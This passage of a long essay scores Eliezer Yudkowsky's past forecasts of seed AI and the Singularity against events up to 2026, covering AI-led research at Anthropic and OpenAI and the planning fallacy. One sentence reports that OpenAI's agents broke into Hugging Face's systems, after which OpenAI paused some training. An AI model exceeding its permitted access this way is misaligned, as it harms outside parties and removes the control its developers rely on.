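In practice that meant admitting he wasn't ready to write code. He found this hard, partly because researchers and the public gave credit to people who had code or were ready to write it once someone paid them. He also thought AI research had no recognised place for a person who intended to build a general AI, knew he couldn't yet, and was trying to find out what was missing. Ben Goertzel disagreed in the comments. He called this ordinary theoretical AI research and said a fair share of academics in the field were already doing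 it.

In the essay, Yudkowsky was recalling a private change of mind six years after it happened, but a message he sent four years before the essay supports part of his account. On 29 December 2004, he told SL4 that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. The message doesn't establish when he first saw the error.

A commenter on the essay cited another message, dated 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and would hand over all his ideas if someone put up at least a hundred million dollars a year. He added that nobody was giving the matter enough attention for that to happen, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". The commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had written this before or after his realisation, but it shows that he still felt short of time at the end of 2002.

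None of his predicted years appears in the 2008 essay. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous catalogue of failed predictions, reports that he moved the institute from building AI to warning about it and publicly cited "this class of prediction as an error". The essay supports neither claim. In it, he confessed that he had been wrong to intend to build something that would have killed people, but he still intended to build AI.

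### Too hard or too dangerous

Two chemists may both end the year without having made a compound, one because she cannot make it and the other because she suspects that it will explode. Only the first has learned that she underestimated the work. With a reliable recipe, she would start at once, but the second would still wait.

Yudkowsky's essay puts him mostly in the second chemist's position. He had no code to run but did not accept that as an excuse, because he had "proposed and intended" to build a gun, load it, point it at his own head and fire. The comparison assumes that the gun would have worked. He acknowledged only in passing that it might not have, when he wrote of what the old designs would have done "insofar as they were coherent enough" to do anything. A failed plan looks more impressive if its author calls it dangerous rather than unworkable. Yudkowsky seems to have known this,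 since he also rejected "I almost destroyed the world!" as too prideful.

The project was behind schedule before he became afraid of it. Brian Atkins had expected programming to begin in late 2001, and a realisation in late 2002 can't explain why it didn't start then. Some of the delay therefore came from underestimation, which the essay barely mentions.

The two reasons are harder to separate from 2002 onwards, because Yudkowsky had changed his idea of what the work involved. Two years before co-founding DeepMind, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected to what he took to be the new plan, which was to solve Friendliness first and then build a powerful AI. Legg thought anyone working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, in which case Yudkowsky was unlikely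 to finish first.

Yudkowsky answered that building AI and making it friendly were a single job. He described Friendly AI as AI with large parts of the space of possible designs ruled out as unstable, and said that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". Legg replied that his point still held. A small group was attempting an even harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so somebody else would probably build AI first, and the group's work would then be unlikely to affect humanity's future.

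Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, defended the delay. He argued that speed is useful only to someone whose plan leads to a good outcome, and that so few designs are safe that an almost safe one is as bad as one that is far from safe. A team that will launch only a safe AI can't launch any sooner by skipping the safety work. This seems right about what such a team should build, but it doesn't address Legg's worry about everyone else. Nesov partly conceded this when he suggested that the safety researchers could try to convince the leading project of the danger and persuade it to let them work on its design.

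If Legg was right about the order of events, Yudkowsky's decision to stop had little bearing on when AI would arrive. The institute lost its target date because he no longer had a plan he was willing to carry out by 2008. But in 1999 he had estimated that other researchers would reach AI by 2020 without him, and nothing in the essay counts against that estimate. If anything, someone who believes that other people's AI would kill everyone has more reason to want a good estimate of when they will finish.

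Yudkowsky told Legg that researchers had to ignore "rivals and the ticking clock" or they would not see what the problem required. He now thought that planning from a deadline, as he had done in *The Plan to Singularity*, encouraged people to skimp on requirements that could not be reduced.

Yudkowsky replaced the deadline with conditions. Samantha Atkins, who had asked to see his development plan in 2001, now asked whether any human could be completely certain that a design would not destroy humanity. He said certainty wasn't the aim. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant, a mathematical proof that the AI had this property when it started (assuming the chips worked correctly), and a formal theory of what would happen when the AI modified itself. He gave no estimate of how long this would take.

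Another reader asked how many years away a hard takeoff would be if humanity spent a trillion dollars a year, or even a hundred billion, on AI research. Yudkowsky answered that a hundred billion a year "could slow down progress quite a bit". He had once thought that a thousandth of that sum would give him a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005.

### Kelly's chart

Outsiders went on using the old dates. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes an observation by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Several of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she showed that the years in which people expected this to become possible matched the years in which they would turn seventy. She didn't keep her data, so Kelly and a researcher made a new chart, using every prediction of the Singularity they could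 find and each forecaster's date of birth.

Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar pattern. His own result was weaker than the law, since only half of the forecasters expected a Singularity within their lifetimes, even assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

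The chart listed Yudkowsky with the year 2005. LessWrong readers later argued about whether he had ever predicted this. One thought it sounded unlikely. Another found the remark about "2005 to 2020" and thought Kelly had been somewhat unreasonable to pick the earlier year. A third quoted the passage in which Yudkowsky says he would "like" the Singularity to occur in 2005, and attributed it to the 2001 edition of *Staring into the Singularity*. If that attribution is correct, Yudkowsky wrote the passage between July 2000 and May 2001.

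The harshest critic in the discussion said that every figure he could check was misleading. Kelly had presented the bottom of Yudkowsky's range as the whole forecast. Kelly had also listed Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom spread his probabilities across the whole century and beyond. He gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said anything from five to 500 years. The critic added that a search for striking statements would miss many people who think a Singularity is probably more than a century away, because they are less likely to consider it worth discussing now.

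The critic was right about Yudkowsky, who had never expected 2005. He had first wished for that year, then made it the preferred target of the *Plan*, and finally used it as the bottom of a deliberately stretched range. If Kelly needed a single year, he could have used 2011 or 2012, the middle of Yudkowsky's real guess of 2008 to 2015. Choosing 2005 made Yudkowsky look as if he had already failed by 2007, when the stretched range still had thirteen years to run. But Yudkowsky had stopped defending that range and had left no prominent replacement for Kelly to use.

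Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and would reach 100 in 2079, so forecasts of 2005, 2020 or even 2070 would all have counted in favour of Kelly's law. His own dates fit badly with Maes's observation that people placed the event just before their own deaths, because he would turn seventy in 2049 and had hoped to see the Singularity at about 25.

Later data also count against the idea. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (-0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait in a set of predictions that MIRI collected.

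### The plan in 2011

The institute still intended to build an AI after it withdrew its forecast dates. A commenter on *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* worried that if the institute ever found enough money and competent researchers, it would go ahead without properly weighing the costs and benefits. The commenter asked it to publish its reasons for each major strategic decision.

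In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that his goals had not changed and that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to achieve them. He planned to write a book on rationality, study mathematics, and then work on decision theory for systems that can modify themselves. After that he would "finish the decision theory and implement it and run the AI".

The first step was now to solve a problem in logic. An AI that rewrites itself needs a reason to trust the reasoning of its next version. If it reasons by formal proof, it might try to prove that whatever its own system proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, because such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to design a self-modifying AI that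 could inspect itself without concluding that it couldn't trust its own proofs. He thought a solution would let people build a self-improving AI and know that it would keep its original goals.

He also repeated the comparison between computers and slow-firing neurons that had once helped him move his forecast for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. This time he concluded only that it should be physically possible to build a mind a million times faster than a human one, and that software probably mattered much more than hardware.

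He guessed that 95% of the difficulty of the decision theory would lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving. He expected to need at least a year of studying mathematics before he could start on it full time.

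## What had happened by 2005, 2010, 2020 and 2026

When Yudkowsky described those plans in 2011, the deadline he had set in *The Plan to Singularity* had just passed. Most of the other dates have passed since. Scoring the forecasts requires deciding what would have counted as success, because people now use "recursive self-improvement" so loosely that some would say it has already happened.

### A strict test and a loose one

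An AI passes the strict test if it improves itself past the human level without human researchers, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI. AI systems pass the loose test if they do a large share of AI research, even if people still choose the problems and check the results. None of the forecasters proposed the loose test, and passing it would not fulfil their forecasts, but it helps distinguish forecasters who were wrong about the date from those who were wrong about the whole course of events.

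In July 2026 two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the definitions of recursive self-improvement in use (METR 2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from an AI's abilities to its own improvement. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, or a process that runs without people. By the widest definition, recursive self-improvement was under way in the 1990s, when Hal Finney pointed out that the people designing faster computers already relied on fast computers.

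The table applies the strict test to AI forecasts and measures each error from the last year of the forecast range to the end of 2026. Most errors are minimums because the predicted event still hasn't happened. For hardware forecasts, the table uses the forecaster's own estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Statement | Made | Kind | Date or range | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
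| Moravec: supercomputers match the brain | 1988 | Projection | About 2010 | Happened in 2002 | 8 years too late |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | Projection | 2005 to 2030 | Open | None yet |
| Yudkowsky: Singularity | 1996 | Projection | About 2025 | Missed | At least 1 year |
| Yudkowsky: computers match the brain | 1998 to 2001 | Projection | 2021 | Happened in 2018 | 3 years too late |
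| Bukatin: the necessary technology exists | About 1998, as recalled in 2010 | Projection | Late 2010 to late 2014 | Disputable | At least 12 years if missed |
| Yudkowsky: seed AI surpasses humans | March 1999 | Projection | 2020 | Missed | At least 6 years |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | By 1999 | Projection | 2010 at the latest | Missed | At least 16 years |
| Yudkowsky: seed AI | 2000 | Target | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed | At least 16 years |
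| Yudkowsky: AI | 2000 | Projection (CRNS) | 2020 | Missed | At least 6 years |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | 2000 | Projection (CRNS) | 2002 to 2020, with 95% probability | Missed | At least 6 years |
| Yudkowsky: Flare ready for AI work | 2000 | Projection | 1 to 2 years after handing it over | Cancelled in 2003 | Never finished |
| Yudkowsky: Singularity | January 2001 | Projection | 2008, in a range up to 2020 | Missed | At least 6 years |
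| Yudkowsky: Singularity, as a date to rely on | January 2001 | Projection | By 2025 | Missed | At least 1 year |
| Goertzel: "a real AI" | April 2001 | Conditional on 15 to 30 staff | 2002 to 2004 | Not scored | None |
| The institute: AI surpasses humans | 2001 | Projection that depends on funding | 2005 to 2020 | Missed | At least 6 years, if the funding sufficed |
| The institute: work finished | After July 2000 | Target | 2008 or so | Missed | At least 18 years |
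| Yudkowsky: AI with $100 million a year | After July 2000 | Conditional wish | 2005 | Not scored; no such funding | None |
| Yudkowsky: Singularity | January 2002 | Projection | 2005 to 2020 | Missed | At least 6 years |

Every projection of AI or nanotechnology whose date has passed was too early, apart from Bukatin's, which is hard to judge. The two forecasts of computer speed were too late. Vinge's range has four years left.

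Yudkowsky made twelve of the eighteen statements, and many of his restate one belief, so they shouldn't count as twelve separate failures. The table includes some forecasts that turned out well, whereas *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is a deliberate selection of bad ones, as its author admits.

That essay is also the source for the earlier nanotechnology date. It quotes Yudkowsky's guess that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010", which he contrasted with a graph of the smallest pieces of material people could manipulate. The graph's line reached single atoms in about 2035. Yudkowsky thought the graph was out of date, because researchers had already spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms. They could move atoms one at a time, but nobody has turned that ability into a programmable machine that builds objects atom by atom, so of the nanotechnology dates he discussed, only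 2035 could still prove right.

The CRNS dates are fairer to score than their assumptions suggest. They assume progress at the pace of 2000 and no help from the other technologies on Yudkowsky's list, but none of those technologies arrived first, and investors eventually gave AI far more money than it had in 2000. The extra money should have made AI arrive sooner, so a miss of six years, if anything, understates the error in the forecast. The dates for two more entries on the list have also passed, and neither adults re-engineered for rationality (2015) nor intelligence-raising headbands (2020) exist.

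### 2005, 2010 and 2020

In 2005 AI met neither test. The institute was still looking for programmers for its final team. That October a driverless car from Stanford won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. This was among the most impressive things an AI had done, but the car could not redesign its own software or do research.

In 2001 Yudkowsky cut his estimate of the necessary computing power to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed the lower figure in 2002, and IBM's BlueGene/L reached about 2.8 × 10^14 in 2005, well above the upper one. If his estimate was right, a fast enough computer existed three years before his 2008 date, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

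His higher estimate of the brain's speed, 10^17 operations per second, dates from 1996 and leads to the same conclusion. The supercomputer Summit passed that speed in June 2018, about three years earlier than his figures implied. His method then added three or four years for the machines to redesign themselves, which puts the Singularity in 2021 or 2022. He was slightly pessimistic about hardware, where his forecast rested on a measured trend, but he wrongly assumed that suitable software would be ready when the hardware was.

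The 2010 deadline passed just before the methods behind today's AI became dominant. IBM's engineers were still preparing Watson for the television quiz it won in February 2011. Watson could answer questions on many subjects, but people had designed and tuned it, and it was not used to design its successor. Mikhail Bukatin, whose own forecast range began in 2010, later dated the start of the deep-learning revolution to December 2012 and the publication of AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs. He added in *Futurist Thought and Singularity* that any single date oversimplifies a more continuous development.

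Six of the table's rows end in 2020. In May of that year OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text and write short pieces of code. Researchers had also spent several years using programs to search for better network designs, but people decided what to search for and what to do with the results. AI therefore passed neither the loose test nor the strict one. An observer in December 2020 could fairly have scored all six forecasts as failures and seen no sign that AI was about to take over its own development. The evidence from 2026 makes the timing error look smaller, at least under the loose test.

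### AI research in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives the AI a high-level request and it completes most of the task under supervision. At AL3 the AI can do large portions of a task, but only under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

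Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so most of the rise took five months. An evaluation in January 2026 would probably have found that AI assisted with research almost everywhere at Anthropic but led very little of it.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set September 2026 as the date for a different milestone, an "automated research intern". On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

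By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday counted as eight hours. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) Agents accounted for about three quarters of the hours worked, but an hour of running time may not produce as much as an hour of a researcher's time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and is a poor guide to how many researchers they could replace.

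OpenAI's other figures show that it still needed people. Over the preceding six months, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents were more useful for fixing the research software. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them.

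AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole project much faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would run less than 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power to run them on.

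These are the developers' own figures, and both companies have something to gain from appearing advanced. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Until they publish, outsiders mostly have to rely on standard tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites one in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, found that one version of Claude could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. These tests confirm that the systems can do long technical tasks, but, as Anthropic itself pointed out, public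 tests can't show how much the systems speed up research inside a company.

On this evidence, AI passed the loose test during 2026, at least at Anthropic, if leading a quarter of the work and assisting with most of the rest counts as a large share. It had not passed the strict test by late 2026. Under the loose test, the 2010 target was about 16 years too early, the projections of 2020 about six, and the 1996 projection of 2025 about one. The 1996 projection was close partly by luck, since Yudkowsky extrapolated it from chip speeds and had replaced it with earlier dates by 2001.

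### Measuring the feedback

Even an AI that could replace every researcher might not set off the runaway growth the forecasters expected. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because improvements could become harder to find or the work could stall for lack of computing power, data or experiments.

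They ask what would happen if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. E is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the efficiency of AI algorithms rises by 1%, counting all the ways one affects the other. If E is above 1, growth keeps speeding up by itself. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth gradually fades.

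This gives a way to measure what Yudkowsky could only assume in 1996. If E is constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. In his four-year series, each interval is half as long as the last, which corresponds to an E of 2.

Cunningham and colleagues could not measure E directly, so they estimated how much more productive AI research becomes when the best models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, growth sustains itself only if the gain is at least 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would mean the feedback was real but still too weak to sustain growth.

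They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the gain per point has been rising. In METR's note, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose". They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none of the evidence overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is good evidence that the world in 2026 had not yet reached the point Yudkowsky had projected for 2008. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, when Vinge's range ends.

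The same research partly answers Robin Hanson's 1996 question of whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries, from farming to semiconductors, in which steady progress has required ever more research. Hanson was right that improvements get harder to find, but this does not by itself stop the intervals from shrinking.

The forecasts also depended on how long each AI would take to produce a better successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky assumed this in his series without saying so. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date, so a forecaster could be right that progress would accelerate but wrong that there would be such a date.

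Developers could also delay the strict test by choice, as Yudkowsky did. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. But a restriction on one model doesn't necessarily slow a laboratory. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for its Astra model, the share of computing power going to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

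### Scoring a probability

Most of the forecasts in the table can be marked only right or wrong, but Yudkowsky attached probabilities to his nanotechnology estimate, so it can be scored more precisely with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible.

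His 95% range for nanotechnology ran from 2002 to 2020, which implies a 97.5% chance of its arriving by the end of 2020 if the other 5% splits evenly. It didn't arrive, so the score is:

(0.975 − 0)² ≈ 0.95

Someone who had no idea and said 50% would have scored 0.25, and a sceptic who said 10% would have scored 0.01. If Yudkowsky's probabilities had been sound, his scores on forecasts like this one would have averaged about 0.02. An event with a 2.5% probability happens about once in forty times, so one bad score can't prove that his probabilities were unsound.

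His narrower range did somewhat better. He put a 65% chance on 2007–2015, which on the same assumption means 82.5% by the end of 2015 and a score of about 0.68. The midpoint of 2012 gives a score of 0.25. These scores all come from one curve about one technology, so averaging them would not add evidence. The choice of deadline can change the score a great deal, and the scores are worst for the deadlines he was most confident about.

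The January 2002 range for the Singularity has no stated probability, so its score depends on the probability assumed. It scores 0.90 as a 90% forecast and 0.72 as a 70% forecast, both much worse than a 50% forecast would have scored.

A target date can't be scored this way because it has no probability attached. Treating Yudkowsky's 2010 target as a claim of certainty, which he had denied making, would give him a score of 1, the worst possible. If he privately thought he had a 10% chance of meeting it, his score would be 0.01, which is excellent. The target is consistent with either probability and any in between. The forecast of AI by 2005 can't be scored either, because it was conditional on funding of a hundred million dollars a year, which never came.

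### Hand-written minds and trained networks

Yudkowsky also predicted in the *Plan* how AI would be built. He expected to need a great deal of brilliant programming and architectural design, and wrote that AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The approach he rejected is a reasonable description of how companies built the systems of 2026.

In his designs, programmers would write functions whose meaning a person could see at once, and build up from simple concepts to a whole mind. Engineers build a modern language model by setting up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, then running a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers until the network predicts text well. Further training rewards it for completing tasks. The engineers write no symbols for concepts such as "three" or "number". Any concepts the model acquires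 are spread across its adjustable numbers, where even its makers struggle to find them.

A seed AI was supposed to read its own source code, understand it, and write a better version. But source code is a small part of what makes a trained network capable. To build a smarter successor, an AI will usually need to prepare data, run experiments and carry out another long round of training, which takes computers and time. The five-hour scenario Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 did not allow for this.

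Yudkowsky kept much of his earlier view of how AI would arrive after abandoning his forecast dates. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he imagined a team that gains some deep new insights, works in a basement for a while, and produces an AI able to reprogram itself. He pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a small change in brain architecture seemed to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on "content", meaning the knowledge a system has. According to the essay, Hanson's view was closer to what happened, though he was not imagining deep learning either.

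The genome argument has held up better than the basement scenario. The program that trains a language model can be quite short because training supplies most of the detail, much as a brain acquires most of its knowledge after birth. In 2020 Bukatin mentioned the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that about ten lines of code might separate existing methods from superhuman AI. Nobody has found those ten lines, but better ideas clearly matter. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, improved algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, twice as fast as the 18-month doubling Yudkowsky had assumed for chips. They add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power, so it is hard to separate the contribution of better ideas from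 that of better hardware.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would learn to program. The *Plan* proposed selling AI as a "quiet, behind-the-scenes programming tool", and by 2026 coding was among the main things businesses bought from AI companies. The Next Web reported that Claude Code alone was making 4.5% of all public changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Being able to program also let AI systems take over part of their developers' research.

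Yudkowsky got the details wrong, since the AI did not grow from Flare or Aicore and the leading companies kept their best models private. Events still followed roughly the order in the first half of the *Plan*. Later in 2000, he had marked that half as possibly unnecessary.

### Staff, computing and money

By 2005 Yudkowsky saw a trade-off between the depth of a theory, the time it takes to carry out, and the number and talent of the people involved. He wrote in the guide for would-be recruits, quoted in *On Deference*, that the project "may be able to get by with fewer people", provided they were brilliant, because the theory he was then using was deeper than anything he had published. No such team has built a general AI.

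OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and the computing power their researchers use would have quickly exhausted the institute's budget. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted $100,000 a year to cover two developers, their equipment and all other expenses. By August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $7,000 a day, enough to exhaust the institute's three-year reserve of $300,000 in about nine weeks. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and these figures exclude the cost of training the models.

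Yudkowsky foresaw that the work might take more money, and the highest level of funding in the *Plan* was $100 million to $1 billion or more. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion. The company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Revenue isn't the same as spending on research, and a dollar bought more in 2000. Even so, Anthropic had taken in many times his top figure without producing an AI that meets the strict test.

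Small groups still produced some of the central ideas. Three people wrote the AlexNet paper, and they trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Eight Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. These cases give some support to Yudkowsky's belief that a few people can make the decisive advance. But AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs that tens of thousands of online workers had helped label, and it ran on chips that a large industry had spent years improving for other customers. The transformer's inventors worked at one of the world's richest companies, and other teams needed years and enormous computers to find out how much it could do.

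AI may yet reduce the number of people needed. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Yudkowsky's small team had depended on AI taking over the programming early, but that began to happen only after large companies had spent years building the systems that made it possible.

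## What the errors show about inside-view forecasting

Yudkowsky could extrapolate chip speeds from a measured trend, but for seed AI he increasingly relied on the details of his own design. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied forecasts based on the details of a particular plan.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision-making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said about 40% had never finished and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years, though his own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish.

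The team's first estimates took the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand. Here those were the chapters already written, the chapters still to write and the pace so far. The expert's second answer took the outside view, which starts from how a reference class of similar past cases turned out. His reference class gave a failure rate as well as a duration, and nobody on the team had considered the failure rate when adding up chapters.

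Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have overrun. According to *Backward planning*, a paper on planning methods, researchers have found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

### The thesis experiment

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their senior theses. The students also estimated how long they would need if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

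| | Average, in days |
|---|---|
| Estimate if everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 |
| Estimate if everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished within the time they had predicted. The average thesis took 1.64 times as long as the average best estimate. Asking the students to imagine disaster raised their estimates, but the average thesis still took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate.

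Buehler and colleagues ran further experiments to find the cause. When students thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and seldom about earlier assignments. They explained past delays by one-off events, such as a broken computer, which gave them a reason to ignore those delays the next time. The bias disappeared when the experimenters made students connect their past experience with the current prediction. People didn't underestimate how long others would take and, if anything, overestimated it.

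In a later experiment, students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. The 99% dates resemble the range Yudkowsky gave in January 2002, which he had stretched to be safe.

### The 2010 plan

In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped to finish by 2005 but expected other AI researchers to take until 2020. The experiments would suggest this kind of gap. He treated Eurisko as the only real attempt at a mind, which gave him a reason to ignore earlier failures. Unlike the students in the experiments, however, he was also too optimistic about everyone else.

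*The Plan to Singularity* estimated the early steps one at a time and added them up. This leaves out work nobody has thought of yet and the chance that a step fails altogether. Twelve of the fourteen stages were required. If each had a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would do so was 28%. At 80% per stage, it was 7%.

That calculation applies only to the plan, because people can drop stages or find another route to the goal. Yudkowsky dropped most of his stages within nine months, and the companies that eventually built capable AI never needed Flare or Aicore. So the low figure is a good reason to distrust the schedule but a poor estimate of the chance that someone would build AI by 2010.

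Ordinary overruns can't explain the size of the error either. If the ten-year plan had overrun by as much as the students' theses, it would have ended in mid-2016, still more than ten years too early. Unlike the students, who knew what a thesis was and could see that others had finished one, Yudkowsky was forecasting the completion of a seed AI, which no one had ever built, and had no list of what it would take.

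*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people can finish with enough time and money, and they can predict it fairly well, at least when they aren't directly involved in the project. Insight means new ideas, and hardly anyone can predict when those will come. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, although they at least know exactly what the conjecture is. Faster chips and Flare were both mostly grind, which makes Flare's cancellation in 2003 a more ordinary planning failure. The architecture of a mind needed insight, and Yudkowsky gave that part whatever time was left before the deadline.

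Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was not the most likely date, so the target alone isn't an example of the planning fallacy. *Backward planning* describes experiments in which people who planned from the end goal back to the present predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forwards. Yudkowsky also worked backwards, from Elisson to Flare, but only to find the steps. He took the date from the deadline.

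### Which reference class was available in 2000

Yudkowsky later recommended the outside view himself. In his 2007 essay *Planning Fallacy*, he told planners to ask how long similar projects had taken and to ignore whatever made their own project special. He warned that the answer would sound "hideously long" and would not account for the reasons their project should be quicker, but he wrote that it was true.

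He limited the advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones. Whether seed AI qualified is debatable, but a forecaster in January 2000 had at least four sets of past cases to consult.

| Reference class | What it suggested in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year projects to build much more intelligent machines | They don't finish in ten years, and may never finish |
| Forecasts of human-level AI whose dates had passed | All too early |
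| Computer scientists surveyed in the early 1970s | Probably after 2014 |
| Years of AI research without success | An even chance by the end of 2044 |

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran for ten years from 1982 and ended without the reasoning machines its planners wanted. Lenat's Cyc, another ten-year project, was still unfinished. These are the closest matches to a ten-year plan for AI, but neither reached its goal, so they are not enough to estimate when a third project would.

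One failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Such failures are a reason to move a date later, but they don't show how much later. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie is more helpful because he asked people who weren't promoting books. Most of them seem to have thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide on forecasting AI, reports a quick comparison in which dates from surveys were 0 to 23 years later than dates from public statements. It attributes the difference to the fact that people seldom write books predicting that nothing exciting will happen for a while.

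The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without success, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. AI research had gone 44 years without success between the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which founded the field, and the end of 1999. The chance of success within the next m years is then:

m / (m + 45)

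That gives about 20% by the end of 2010, 32% by the end of 2020 and 50% by the end of 2044. The rule is crude because it implies a 50% chance of success in the field's first year and leaves out money, computing power and progress. Even so, a forecaster who used it for 2020 would have had a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with 0.72 or worse for Yudkowsky's range of January 2002.

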